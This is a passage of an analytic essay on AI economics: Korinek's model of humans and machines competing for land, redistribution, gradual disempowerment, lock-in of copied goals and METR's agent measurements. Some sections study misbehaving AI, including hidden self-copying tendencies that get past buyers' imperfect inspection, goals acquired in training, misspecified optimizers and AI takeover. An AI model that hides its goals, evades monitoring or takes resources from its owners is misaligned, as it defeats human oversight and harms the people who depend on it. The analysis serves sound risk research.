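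Governments could redistribute the gains instead. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this could leave everyone better off, particularly when wages fall because of a fixed factor. If digital workers make pasture scarce, its owners can charge higher rent without doing anything to earn it. Taxing that extra rent doesn't reduce the amount of pasture, whereas taxing looms might lead people to build fewer. The government can therefore compensate workers out of the rent without reducing production, and still leave landowners with more than they had before.

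Taxing income from natural resources could raise a lot of revenue. If natural resources earn 5% of all income and output per person grows 20-fold, a 100% tax on those earnings would raise enough to give each person an amount equal to today's average output per person.

Taxing land would help less if wages fell because investors moved equipment to automated factories. Most of the gains would then go to the owners of machines, which people have to keep building. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest taxing windfalls on existing capital, but they admit that old capital is hard to separate in practice from new investment, which the tax would discourage. They also suggest shorter patents, so that the benefits of an invention reach consumers sooner, although this could slow invention. Restrepo proposes treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns from it.

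Korinek and Stiglitz regard compensation for workers as a form of insurance rather than charity. They argue that people who didn't yet know whether they would be workers or machine owners would have wanted insurance against an invention that destroyed the value of their work. Nobody could buy that insurance, because insurers can't write a contract about something that no one has invented yet. Redistribution gives workers roughly what it would have paid.

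Trammell thinks most people's income would eventually come from investments or redistribution even if wages stayed high. He suggests that full automation could reduce inequality, because governments now limit taxes on productive people partly to avoid discouraging them from working, and taxes wouldn't discourage robots. But robot owners might build fewer robots if taxes were too high, and would have a strong reason to oppose those taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz leave aside the politics of redistribution, which they say may be even harder than the economics.

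## Competition for resources between humans and digital workers

Even if wages collapse, people can live well as long as they own enough, or receive enough from those who do. But their income has to buy food and housing, which take some of the same resources that digital workers would use. Sheep and bees can share a meadow because sheep eat grass and bees collect nectar. If the beekeeper plows up the meadow to plant lavender, the sheep go hungry, even though bees don't eat grass. Growing food and powering digital workers could conflict in the same indirect way, since wheat and solar panels both need land.

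### Humans and machines in one model

Economists normally treat what people use up as consumption, the purpose of production, and what machines use up as investment, a means to that purpose. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats the two alike. In his model humans and machines both absorb resources and supply work, and the number of each changes according to

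L′ = G(x)·L

where L is the number this period, L′ is the number next period and x is what each one absorbs. G rises with x. When x equals the subsistence cost, G is 1 and the population stays constant. Food and electricity are very different things, but as Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "the basic economic function is the same."

Korinek's machines are digital workers, although the equation doesn't require them to have goals or feelings. Steam engines had neither, but they used coal and iron, and mine owners built more of them when the engines paid for themselves.

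Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applies the same accounting to the United States. In 2018, consumption equaled 68% of GDP, investment 18% and government spending 17%. (The total exceeds 100% because Americans imported more than they exported.) Korinek counts the investment as resources that machines absorb, and he thinks the true figure is much higher because firms record most such spending as ordinary expenses. But investment includes new houses, and firms mostly invest to sell things to people, so the 18% is not evidence that machines already take resources from humans.

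### An example with different owners

Korinek combines the two kinds of worker with a fixed supply of land:

Y = T^α·(Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−α)

Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, Ah and Am are how much work each one does, and T is land. His slides give no numbers, so here are some invented ones. Suppose α is one half, T is 1, each human and each machine needs 1 unit of output a year, and a machine does four times as much work as a person. Then

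Y = T^½·(Lh + 4Lm)^½

Without machines, 1 million people produce 1 million units, exactly what they need. If they share the land equally, half of each person's income is a wage and half is rent.

Now suppose that people own the land and can also build machines. The first machine adds 2 units of output a year and uses 1, so its owners gain 1. People keep building machines until another would add only as much output as it uses. By then there are two thirds of a million machines, and output has doubled to 2 million units. The machines use a third of this, leaving enough to support 4/3 million people. Each person's wage has fallen to 0.25 units, a quarter of subsistence, and the other 0.75 comes from rent.

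If machines own everything, there are 4 million of them and no humans. A person who arrived looking for work could earn 0.125, an eighth of what it takes to survive. A company that spent all its income on more machines, and that nobody could stop, would have the same effect even if the law didn't let machines own land.

Ownership can also be divided:

| Humans' share of the land | Humans (millions) | Machines (millions) | Human wage |
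|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.21 | 1.40 | 0.19 |
| 56% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.52 | 3.05 | 0.14 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.00 | 0.125 |

In the third row, people own five ninths of the land, just enough to keep their population as large as it was before machines. Total output has tripled, but the whole increase goes to machines.

Less capable machines would not benefit these landowners. A machine that did 1.5 times as much work as a person would add only 0.75 units and consume 1, leaving less for people, so people who owned everything would build none. In the example, machines have to be more than twice as productive as humans to add more than they consume. In later slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) calls the situation below this threshold competition and the situation above it symbiosis. Above the threshold, however, people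 benefit only if they own enough.

Ownership matters even more as machines improve. If a machine does 40 times as much work as a person, the human wage falls to 0.025 even when people own all the land. But the rent from that land can support about 10 million people, compared with none if machines own everything. People also need only 5% of the land, instead of 56%, to keep their population at 1 million.

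The example assumes that people have more children whenever they can afford them, as in the Malthusian regime. People in rich countries stopped doing that long ago. If the population stays at 1 million and owns all the land, each person gets 1.25 units with the original machines and about 10 with the better ones. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading guide, quotes a bleaker scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which most humans might be "idle rentiers" whose savings barely support them. In the example, people become that poor only if they own very little or multiply until each person's rent is small.

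### Three conditions that would prevent human decline

Korinek next assumes that machines keep getting more productive. He concludes that both the human wage and the number of humans will then fall toward zero, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- Machines own nothing beyond their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed inputs that human goods require.
- Machines need some good that only human work can provide.

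His slides state this result without a proof, but the example can serve as a partial test.

A complete ban on machines owning land looks stricter than necessary. If machines held a tenth of the land in the example, there would be 1.31 million people instead of 1.33 million. If people kept even a small constant share of the land, better machines would raise the rent on it, so the human population would grow. A rule would only need to keep the human share from shrinking continually. Owning land protects the size of the human population but not wages, which fall toward zero in the example whoever owns the land.

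Human work is essential to machines today because people build and repair the chip plants and power stations. As long as this is true, a growing machine population needs people and has to pay them enough to live on. But Korinek's condition can hold even if machines need few people. If one human technician could look after 10,000 digital workers, 300 billion digital workers would need 30 million technicians, fewer than 1 in 200 of the people alive now. Jobs that exist because people like to deal with other people, such as the priesthood, don't protect people in this way, because machines don't need them done. And if Restrepo is right that machines eventually do some of every kind of essential work, this protection will disappear.

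### Whether food and electricity can stay separate

The remaining condition is the most appealing because it would let both populations grow without any rules about ownership. It is also the hardest to meet, because it requires machines to have no use for any scarce resource needed to produce human food, housing or medicine. Crops need land, fresh water and fertilizer, which takes a lot of energy to make. Data centers also need land and energy, and many use water for cooling.

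Still, an overlap in resource needs doesn't have to be serious. If there were ninety digital workers for every human worker, or about 300 billion in total, and each used 360 watts, solar panels covering roughly 3 million square kilometers could power them. That is a little less than the area of India, or about 3% of the world's habitable land, and most of the panels could be in deserts where nobody farms.

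But if the number of digital workers kept doubling every ten months, as Nvidia's installed computing power recently has, it would grow 32-fold in a little over four years. At the same efficiency, the solar panels powering them would then cover nearly all habitable land. Better chips or panels in space could postpone this, and Korinek and Stiglitz think it conceivable that very capable machines would overcome one shortage after another. Otherwise, having different needs can delay competition between humans and digital workers for long only if growth is slow or something else stops it.

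Prices would change how people used land long before it all ran out. A hectare of solar panels at the same output could power about 1,000 digital workers. If each earned its owner $100 a year after other costs, the hectare would bring in $100,000 a year. If the same hectare would otherwise yield $1,500 worth of wheat, its owner would switch to panels unless the law forbade it or nobody needed more digital workers.

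*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a future in which humans have already lost all economic power. In region after region, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, until most of the remaining humans starve. This outcome depends on people having almost no income. If people owned the farmland, they could lease it for far more than the crop was worth and buy their food. As farmland became scarce, food prices would rise until farming paid as well as solar power, so some land would stay in crops for as long as enough people could afford the food.

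People who lived on wages would be in more danger. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, and points out that producing food takes a lot of energy. Suppose someone earns $100 a day and spends $10 on food. If wages fall by 95%, and food prices fall by half along with energy prices, that person will earn $5 a day and need all of it for food.

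The human population could also decline without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that if land and energy become expensive, more people might decide that they can't afford enough space and education for two children. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is roughly a quarter smaller than the last. Birth rates in rich countries are already below replacement for other reasons, so it would be hard to tell from population figures alone whether competition with machines was causing a decline.

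Early prosperity would not show that the danger had passed. Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines to compete at first mainly for things that most people hardly use, such as silicon, while everyone benefits from cheaper goods. They expect competition for land and energy to come later, when there are many more machines.

Machines can also harm people without competing with them for resources. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI that runs the whole economy to maximize consumption but defines consumption in a way that leaves out something vital, such as fresh water or breathable air. Providing the missing good uses resources and adds nothing to the AI's goal, so the AI provides as little as possible. In a market economy, people could buy fresh water, but nobody sells breathable air, so laws against pollution would be necessary even if machines and humans needed entirely different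 inputs.

### Why copied workers might earn no more than their upkeep

Digital workers would compete with each other even more directly than with people. If a worker earns more than a copy costs, investors will make copies until the difference disappears. Gizmodo quotes Hanson as saying that the wage for each job would then have to cover the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good candidates to compete for the job.

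Suppose the hardware for each copy costs $15,500 a year and training an excellent tax lawyer costs $2 million. If 10,000 copies each work for a year, training adds $200 per copy. If attracting a second candidate takes another $300, the wage comes to $16,000 once chips are plentiful, however valuable the legal advice is.

Most of Hanson's uploads could refuse to work for so little, but as with the contract lawyers, a few willing ones would be enough to keep wages low. In his 1994 essay, Hanson adds that evolution would eventually favor uploads who value life even when it is hard or short.

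In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes the social life of digital workers in detail. The economist Bryan Caplan objects (Econlib, 2016) that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, selfless workaholics with little personal life. If Caplan is right, the argument about wages still holds, because docile workers would accept low pay even more readily. They would also be less likely to demand land or savings of their own, which would make it easier for humans to keep theirs.

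A digital worker could have a pleasant life on a subsistence wage, which would cover its electricity and hardware, since a nice virtual house might cost almost nothing extra. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the wage could be too low to support obsolete digital minds, as well as humans. If a newer model did the same work on half the hardware, copying it would halve the wage, and the older model could no longer pay for its own chips. Its owner would probably delete it and install the new one.

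Shulman and Bostrom also argue that welfare payments might not solve the problem if digital workers could claim them. Suppose a government pays every resident $20,000 a year and a digital resident costs $16,000 a year to run. Anyone could profit by creating more residents, so no budget would be large enough. The government would have to limit copying or eligibility for the payments. They add that digital minds could have a strong moral claim to scarce resources if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten of them for a year. That argument applies only if digital workers have interests that matter morally, but if they do, humans can't assume that a fair division would favor them over digital workers.

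Caplan and Hanson discussed the long-run future and found that they nearly agreed. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan summarizes their view as humans living well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough for their own upkeep. The worked example produces this outcome if people own the land and have few children.

### When the machines are property

An obvious objection to Korinek's model is that machines aren't a rival population. A farmer doesn't compete with her tractor for diesel, because she buys the diesel to produce more from her land. If digital workers became useless to people, their owners would stop paying for the electricity to run them, much as American farmers stopped breeding horses.

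The model covers this case. When people own all the land, machines absorb only what they add to output, and people get the rest. Korinek says this can mean either that humans own the machines or that the machines are free but "broke". In the example, a free machine would earn 1 unit and spend it all on upkeep, so its former owner would be no worse off. The objection is therefore right as long as humans own the land and machines serve their owners.

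But even if humans own everything, the owners can be a small minority. In the example, someone without land earns 0.25, which is too little to survive on. In the old Malthusian world, the number of landless workers would eventually have stopped falling, because wages rose when there were fewer workers, as they did after the Black Death. Here the landowners would replace each missing worker with a quarter of a machine, so the wage would stay at 0.25 until no landless workers were left. Human ownership protects landless workers only if the owners share the rent with them.

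Owners also don't always control what they own. Korinek points to corporations, which accumulate wealth and spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while their shareholders have limited control. Shareholders can at least sell their shares or replace the managers, though replacing them would be harder if only digital workers understood how the company operated.

### Machines that make too many copies

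Owners could also lose out because they can't tell good software from bad. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy where people own all the firms and all of a fixed supply of electricity, and can unplug any machine. The software on each machine divides the machine's output between goods for people and copies of the machine, which carry the same software.

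For example, suppose output is 4HE/(H + E), where H is the number of machines and E is electricity, fixed at 1. With one machine, output is 2 units. Machines last a single period, so one unit of output goes to replacing the machine and people consume the other. No other number of machines would let people consume more.

Now suppose an error makes a few machines produce 1.1 copies of themselves and only 0.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell these machines from the others, they pay the same price for both and supply both with the same amount of electricity. The faulty machines then increase by 10% each generation. If one machine in a thousand is faulty at first, there are as many faulty machines as normal ones after about 73 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that when buyers can't observe the software, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines. In the illustration, there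 would be 3 units of machines, and their entire output of 3 units would be used to replace them.

People would still own every firm and all the electricity, but nobody would pay for the electricity because it would no longer produce goods people want. This result is troubling for anyone who hopes that owning land or energy will be enough.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for the extra copies. A firm with a faulty machine then loses money by running it, so the firm uses less electricity and the fault dies out. But buyers who can read the software almost perfectly are no safer in the long run than buyers who can't read it at all.

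Suppose buyers measure how many copies each machine makes, with errors of up to 10% either way, and large errors are rarer than small ones. They scrap any batch with a reading that a normal machine couldn't produce. A machine that makes 5% too many copies might exceed that limit one time in eight. It would then leave 0.92 surviving copies on average, so its line would die out. A machine that makes 1% too many would exceed the limit once in 200 times and leave 1.005 surviving copies on average, so its line would grow. As the excess gets smaller, the chance of catching it falls much faster than the advantage it gives, so a small enough fault always spreads.

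This result holds only if the largest measurement errors are rare. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1% excess one time in 20, and it would die out. Ely and Szentes's assumption about errors is natural, but it means better-designed measurements could help more than their result suggests.

The spread could also be very slow. If a fault starts in one machine in a million and spreads by 0.5% a generation, faulty machines take about 2,800 generations to become as numerous as the rest. If machines last five years, that is 14,000 years, and people would have plenty of time to notice that goods were getting scarcer. If machines lasted only a week, it would take 54 years.

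Ely and Szentes assume that each machine copies its own software onto the next. A firm could instead prevent copying errors by installing every machine's software from one master file and checking that the copy matches. But a firm that uses AI to design or train the next AI has no master file to compare the new system with. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that developers can't fully specify what they want an AI agent to do, so they can't be sure what it is optimizing. A tendency to favor more spending on AI could therefore arise in training and survive because it looked like good management. Ely and Szentes's model is more convincing as a warning about such hidden tendencies than about random errors in code.

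*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also describes AI agents that compete with human consumption for resources. It predicts that the damage will appear suddenly, because agents that take unchecked shortcuts leave hidden faults in systems everyone depends on, and many of these systems may fail at once. In a more hopeful case, output grows fast enough to support both the agents and a large rise in human consumption.

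### Keeping enough of the land

People might also give up their land voluntarily. Korinek and Stiglitz think machines may be more patient than people, and may earn more from land and so outbid human buyers for it. Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and spend part of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. Law-abiding companies own the other 1%, reinvest everything in machines, and grow by 10% a year. After about 99 years, the companies own half of all wealth.

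Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest limiting people's right to sell. Humans who couldn't transfer their land to machines would have a kind of "reservation" that they could keep using however expensive land became elsewhere. Energy gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Alternatively, a government could pay everyone an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. A fixed payment of $20,000 would lose most of its value if those prices rose tenfold.

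A right to lease out land would be worth much more than a right only to farm it. In the example with the better machines, rent from 5% of the land supports 1 million people. If people had to work that land themselves without machines, it would support only about 50,000.

All these arrangements rely on property rights. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading guide, lists strong protection of property among the assumptions behind Bostrom's forecast that people who own capital will become very rich. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that very intelligent machines might find ways around property rights. They note that owners have not always been cleverer than those they controlled, and that people could still threaten to switch off the computers. But if the gap in intelligence grew too large, they think humans would be as unable to enforce their rights as a two-year-old among adults. However,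 courts protect young children's inheritance until they grow up, and human owners could rely on similar protection for as long as the courts and the police remained willing and able to enforce it.

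## Whether the change would be lasting or only faster

Even explosive growth might only bring the world to the same place a few centuries early. It would be a trajectory change only if something were still different by the time slower growth would have caught up.

### Arriving early and ending up somewhere else

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height is the value humanity produces per year, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. This works with any theory of value that allows adding up value over time. Ord describes four simple ways to change the curve.

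| Change | Effect on the curve | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens a fixed number of years sooner | (Final height − present height) × years gained |
| Speed-up | Everything happens a fixed percentage faster | (Final height − average height) × fraction of time saved × duration |
| Gain | The curve rises by a fixed amount | Amount × duration |
| Enhancement | The curve rises by a fixed percentage | Percentage × average height × duration |

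The first two formulas assume that humanity's end date stays the same. The length of the future appears in every row except the first.

Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today. Without digital workers, annual output rises in a straight line to 10 units over 400 years and then stays there. With them, the rise takes 100 years, which adds 1,350 units in total. The table compares reaching the 10-unit ceiling early with raising that ceiling by 1% from year 400 onward.

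| How long humanity lasts | Value added by arriving 300 years early | Value added by a 1% higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 16% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 years | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The two changes are worth the same if humanity lasts about 14,000 years. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million.

Early arrival still matters a great deal to the people who live through those 400 years. It would also matter more to someone who gives less weight to welfare the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth as much as one today. Ord rejects this kind of discounting, partly because experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to when *other* people receive a benefit.

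Digital workers would raise the pace of growth, so they look more like a speed-up than an advancement. Ord counts the agricultural and industrial revolutions as large speed-ups. But if value stays at a ceiling for nearly all of the million years, its average is close to its final level, and moving faster adds little. If value kept rising in a straight line for the whole period, moving 1% faster would add 1% to the total. Limited land and energy suggest a ceiling on Earth, although settling other planets could postpone it for a very long time.

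Faster growth might also bring humanity's end closer. If people eventually destroy themselves with some new technology, and digital workers bring that technology 300 years early, the curve in the example loses 1,650 units instead of gaining 1,350. As Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the case for speeding up progress in general is weak because we know so little about whether doing so would hasten humanity's end. He suggests either learning more about this or advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others.

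### Power that came from being needed

People have some control over governments and economies because they vote and choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that being needed may have given them even more control than voting and buying do. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

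Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which 60 are wages, and the government taxes all income at 30%. It collects 30 units, 18 of them from wages. If digital workers raise output to 1,000 units while wages stay at 60, it collects 300 units, still only 18 of them from wages. A general strike, which would once have stopped the whole economy, now threatens 6% of the government's revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to governments funded by oil, which don't need to tax their citizens and so can pay less attention to them and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Saudi Arabia, which has no tax on its citizens' wages and no elected parliament, fits this description. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, and Botswana has held regular elections since independence despite relying heavily on diamonds. Existing institutions seem to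 matter at least as much as the source of revenue.

Retired people also show that rights can outlast economic usefulness. They do little paid work, but governments pay them pensions and politicians compete for their votes. Courts protect their houses and savings as they protect anyone else's.

In all these cases, though, humans enforce the law. A Norwegian government that canceled elections would need soldiers and police to obey it, and many would probably refuse. Digital soldiers and police could remove that check, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Automating the security forces may therefore threaten political rights more than automating factories does, and a country could allow automated factories but forbid automated security forces.

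The loss of this check could also make the change last. In the past, governments that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed because they depended on those people. A government with digital workers and soldiers could survive while treating its citizens badly.

People could lose influence without it feeling like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues compare one version of this loss to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence over the states around them. People might similarly be rich and well entertained while machines made the important decisions.

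Paying everyone an income from what the machines produce would help with poverty, but it could worsen the political problem, because citizens would come to depend on the state for income just as it stopped needing them. People who owned land or shares directly would be less exposed, as long as the courts continued to protect their property.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies a shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Voters might interrupt that progress if they saw their influence shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be hard, because firms that profit from automation would use their wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example is better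 evidence that money can delay a response than that it can prevent one. Delay would be more dangerous with digital workers, since voters could lose the means to respond before they acted.

### Whether an early lead compounds

The first owners of digital workers could use their earnings to buy more of them. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, suggests that a few months' lead in developing AI that automates science could become the equivalent of a lead of several centuries in technology. He gives no model, but the growth formulas indicate when this could happen.

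If two countries both grow by 30% a year and one starts two years ahead, the leader's economy stays 1.69 times as large as the follower's. Under hyperbolic growth, the lead widens. Suppose each country's output is 1 divided by the number of years until its own curve reaches infinity, and the leader is one year ahead. The leader's economy is 10% larger ten years before its curve reaches infinity, twice as large one year before, and about eleven times as large five weeks before. A widening lead therefore requires either accelerating growth or some other advantage, such as a higher saving rate.

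It also requires rivals to keep relying on their own discoveries. A rival that obtains a copy of the leader's software gets equally good workers for the price of the chips. Britain tried and failed to keep its machines from other countries, and the American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century.

But a temporary lead can have permanent results if the leader uses it to take something that rivals can't copy. European colonists had better ships and weapons than Native Americans for only a few centuries, but the countries they founded still hold most of the land. The first owners of digital workers could use their advantage to buy land and energy supplies, or to stop other countries from building chips. Control over land would be especially important if Korinek is right that the share of land humans own determines how many humans the economy can support.

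### Goals that pass unchanged to every copy

Many emperors and dictators have wanted their rule to last forever. Karnofsky lists several reasons they failed. They died, and their heirs wanted different things. New generations grew up with new values. No government could watch everyone, and droughts or shortages disrupted their plans. Many modern governments have also wanted to improve society rather than keep it unchanged. He argues that technology could weaken all these sources of change, particularly if society consisted largely of "digital people", his term for human-like minds that run on computers. Digital people need not age, and an exact copy starts with the same goals as the original.

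Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government could use AI to preserve a constitution. The government would train an AI to enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in several places. It would also restart the original from time to time to check that later versions still followed the same rules, much as American judges might consult James Madison about the Constitution if he were alive.

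Storing several copies can make software extremely durable. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and once a year the government restores every copy to match the majority. With five copies, a majority becomes corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With eleven, that happens less than once in two billion years.

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If a hacker or a hidden design flaw has one chance in a thousand each year of corrupting all of them, the system lasts about 1,000 years on average, however many copies there are. Copying also preserves mistakes: an AI enforcing a constitution would have to apply it to situations its writers never imagined, and could apply it badly for a very long time.

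Even if a worker's goals can be preserved, people may choose not to preserve them. Companies replace software when something better becomes available, and a country that refused to do so could fall behind its rivals. Goals could also drift unintentionally, as in Ely and Szentes's model of machines that make too many copies.

Long-lived institutions have usually decayed or changed a great deal. The Catholic Church has lasted far longer than any present government, but it now accepts lending at interest, which it once condemned as a sin. Forethought answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change, and compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. That is true, but the comparison shows only that history could settle.

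Karnofsky also argues that the change could be permanent, because a society that is open to change can close itself off at any time and might then never reopen. If the chance of closing permanently were 1% a century, it would be 63% over 10,000 years. If digital people thought a thousand times as fast as humans, they would experience a century in about five weeks and 10,000 years in about a decade.

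Rivalry between societies is the hardest source of change to remove, because even a government with complete control at home can face attack from abroad. Karnofsky thinks this rivalry could end if one power became dominant, if the major powers agreed to divide up territory, or if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Even if rivalry continued, its outcome might be predictable, with the most productive and aggressive digital workers eventually holding most of the resources, whatever anyone wanted. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in this reasoning and considers it one of the less developed parts of his case.

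A lasting change could also be good. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* suggests that the technology that could keep a dictator in power could also prevent one from ever taking power, or protect basic rights indefinitely.

### What would have happened anyway

Ord judges whether an event changed history by asking whether it would have happened later anyway. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it start earlier. But the phonetic alphabet appeared only once. Historians still debate whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened if it had not begun as it did.

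Digital workers look more like farming. Any society that can build them will have strong reasons to do so, especially if its rivals might build them first. If every such society eventually does, building them now instead of 50 years from now only makes the change happen sooner. Preventing them forever would require a worldwide ban that nobody ever broke, upheld by the kind of permanent institution that people have never managed to build.

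The loss of human leverage could still be an enormous change compared with a world that never had digital workers. But once digital workers arrive, this loss is probably the hardest change to avoid, because it would follow wherever machines did most of the work, no matter who built them. People have more choice about when digital workers arrive, who owns them and what goals they have.

Timing could matter mainly by affecting ownership and goals. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the government, the police and the army with the copies. The same technology would be less dangerous in a country with independent courts and many competing owners. Rules that delayed digital workers by 20 years would, through the delay alone, make very little difference over a million years. They could matter far more if voters used those years to decide who would own digital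 workers and who could give orders to digital soldiers.

Forethought argues that it is hard to worry about the long-run effects of an AI takeover while also believing that the effects of such choices will fade over thousands of years and that only human extinction has predictable long-run effects. Machines that seized power would probably build a civilization of their own. Anyone who says it would be worse than a human civilization has to believe that an event this century can predictably affect how good a civilization will be in the distant future.

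Forethought estimates that the variance in how valuable the future could be will fall by about a third by the end of this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is one author's judgment, and nobody can reliably measure that variance. But even if the true figure is much smaller, the choice of owners and goals would matter more over a million years than arriving three centuries early.

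### Whether digital workers' own lives count

If digital workers have experiences that matter morally, they could account for most of the height of Ord's curve. Suppose there are 90 of them for every human, and each human life adds 1 unit of value a year. The yearly total per human is then 10 units if each digital life adds 0.1, but −8 if each is slightly bad, at −0.1. How owners treated their digital workers could therefore matter more than anything that happened to humans.

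Nobody knows whether digital workers would have such experiences. *Digital Minds*, an essay on research priorities, calls it highly uncertain whether designs that produce consciousness would have any commercial value. If those designs did, companies could very quickly create an enormous conscious population, perhaps without knowing it was conscious.

Shulman and Bostrom consider the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They also argue that some digital minds could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, for instance because they think faster or feel more intense pleasure. They call such minds "super-beneficiaries" and list fast copying as one reason to expect them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects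 that including copying confuses the number of minds with what each one can enjoy. The objection is fair, but a large enough population could outweigh humanity even if no single member was a super-beneficiary.

Voting would raise a similar problem, since a rich candidate could win an election by making enough copies of a loyal supporter. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Someone with 99 copies would then have a hundredth of a vote, and so would each copy. They argue that rules like this need not discriminate against digital minds if we would accept the same rules for humans who could copy themselves.

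They also propose a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. This would be almost as good for the digital minds as having everything. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, humans' share would be a hundred times today's total output.

That promise would be hard to keep once digital minds vastly outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other things, creating digital minds that want to keep it and would pass this wish on to later generations. This might work if goals do persist, but it might be unfair to those minds. Parents routinely teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object if parents altered their children's genes to guarantee that respect.

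## Whether present AI systems meet the conditions

A digital worker has to do a whole human job, and its owner has to be able to copy it. Companies can clearly copy today's AI systems, since they only have to load the same model file onto more chips. It is harder to judge whether these systems can do a whole job. They can do some tasks that take a skilled person many hours, but they fail at others that take a few minutes, and most published tests cover only work on a computer.

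### What AI agents can finish on their own

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task in steps, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take people. METR gets most of these times by paying skilled people to do the tasks, which come from programming, machine learning and computer security. It gives each task to an agent six times and estimates how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than people do.

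AI systems' time horizons have grown quickly. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, but only 27 minutes at 80% success. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80%.

The latest figures are much less certain. METR warns that its older set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that plausible values for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Equal steps on METR's chart also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI.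 Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Agents kept improving rapidly at tasks a computer can check but did worse at tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy when a program either runs or crashes, but hard when nobody will know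 for a year whether a research idea was good.

Even an agent with an eight-hour horizon wouldn't necessarily be able to do a day's work in an ordinary job. METR compares its agents to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the company's code or customers and so take longer than experienced staff. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite end, while a bookkeeper, for example, has to ask a client about a missing receipt and may have to decide whether to believe the answer.

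OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Nobody outside the company has checked these estimates.

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the length of a task would reduce a 46% success rate to about 21%, not 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to users.

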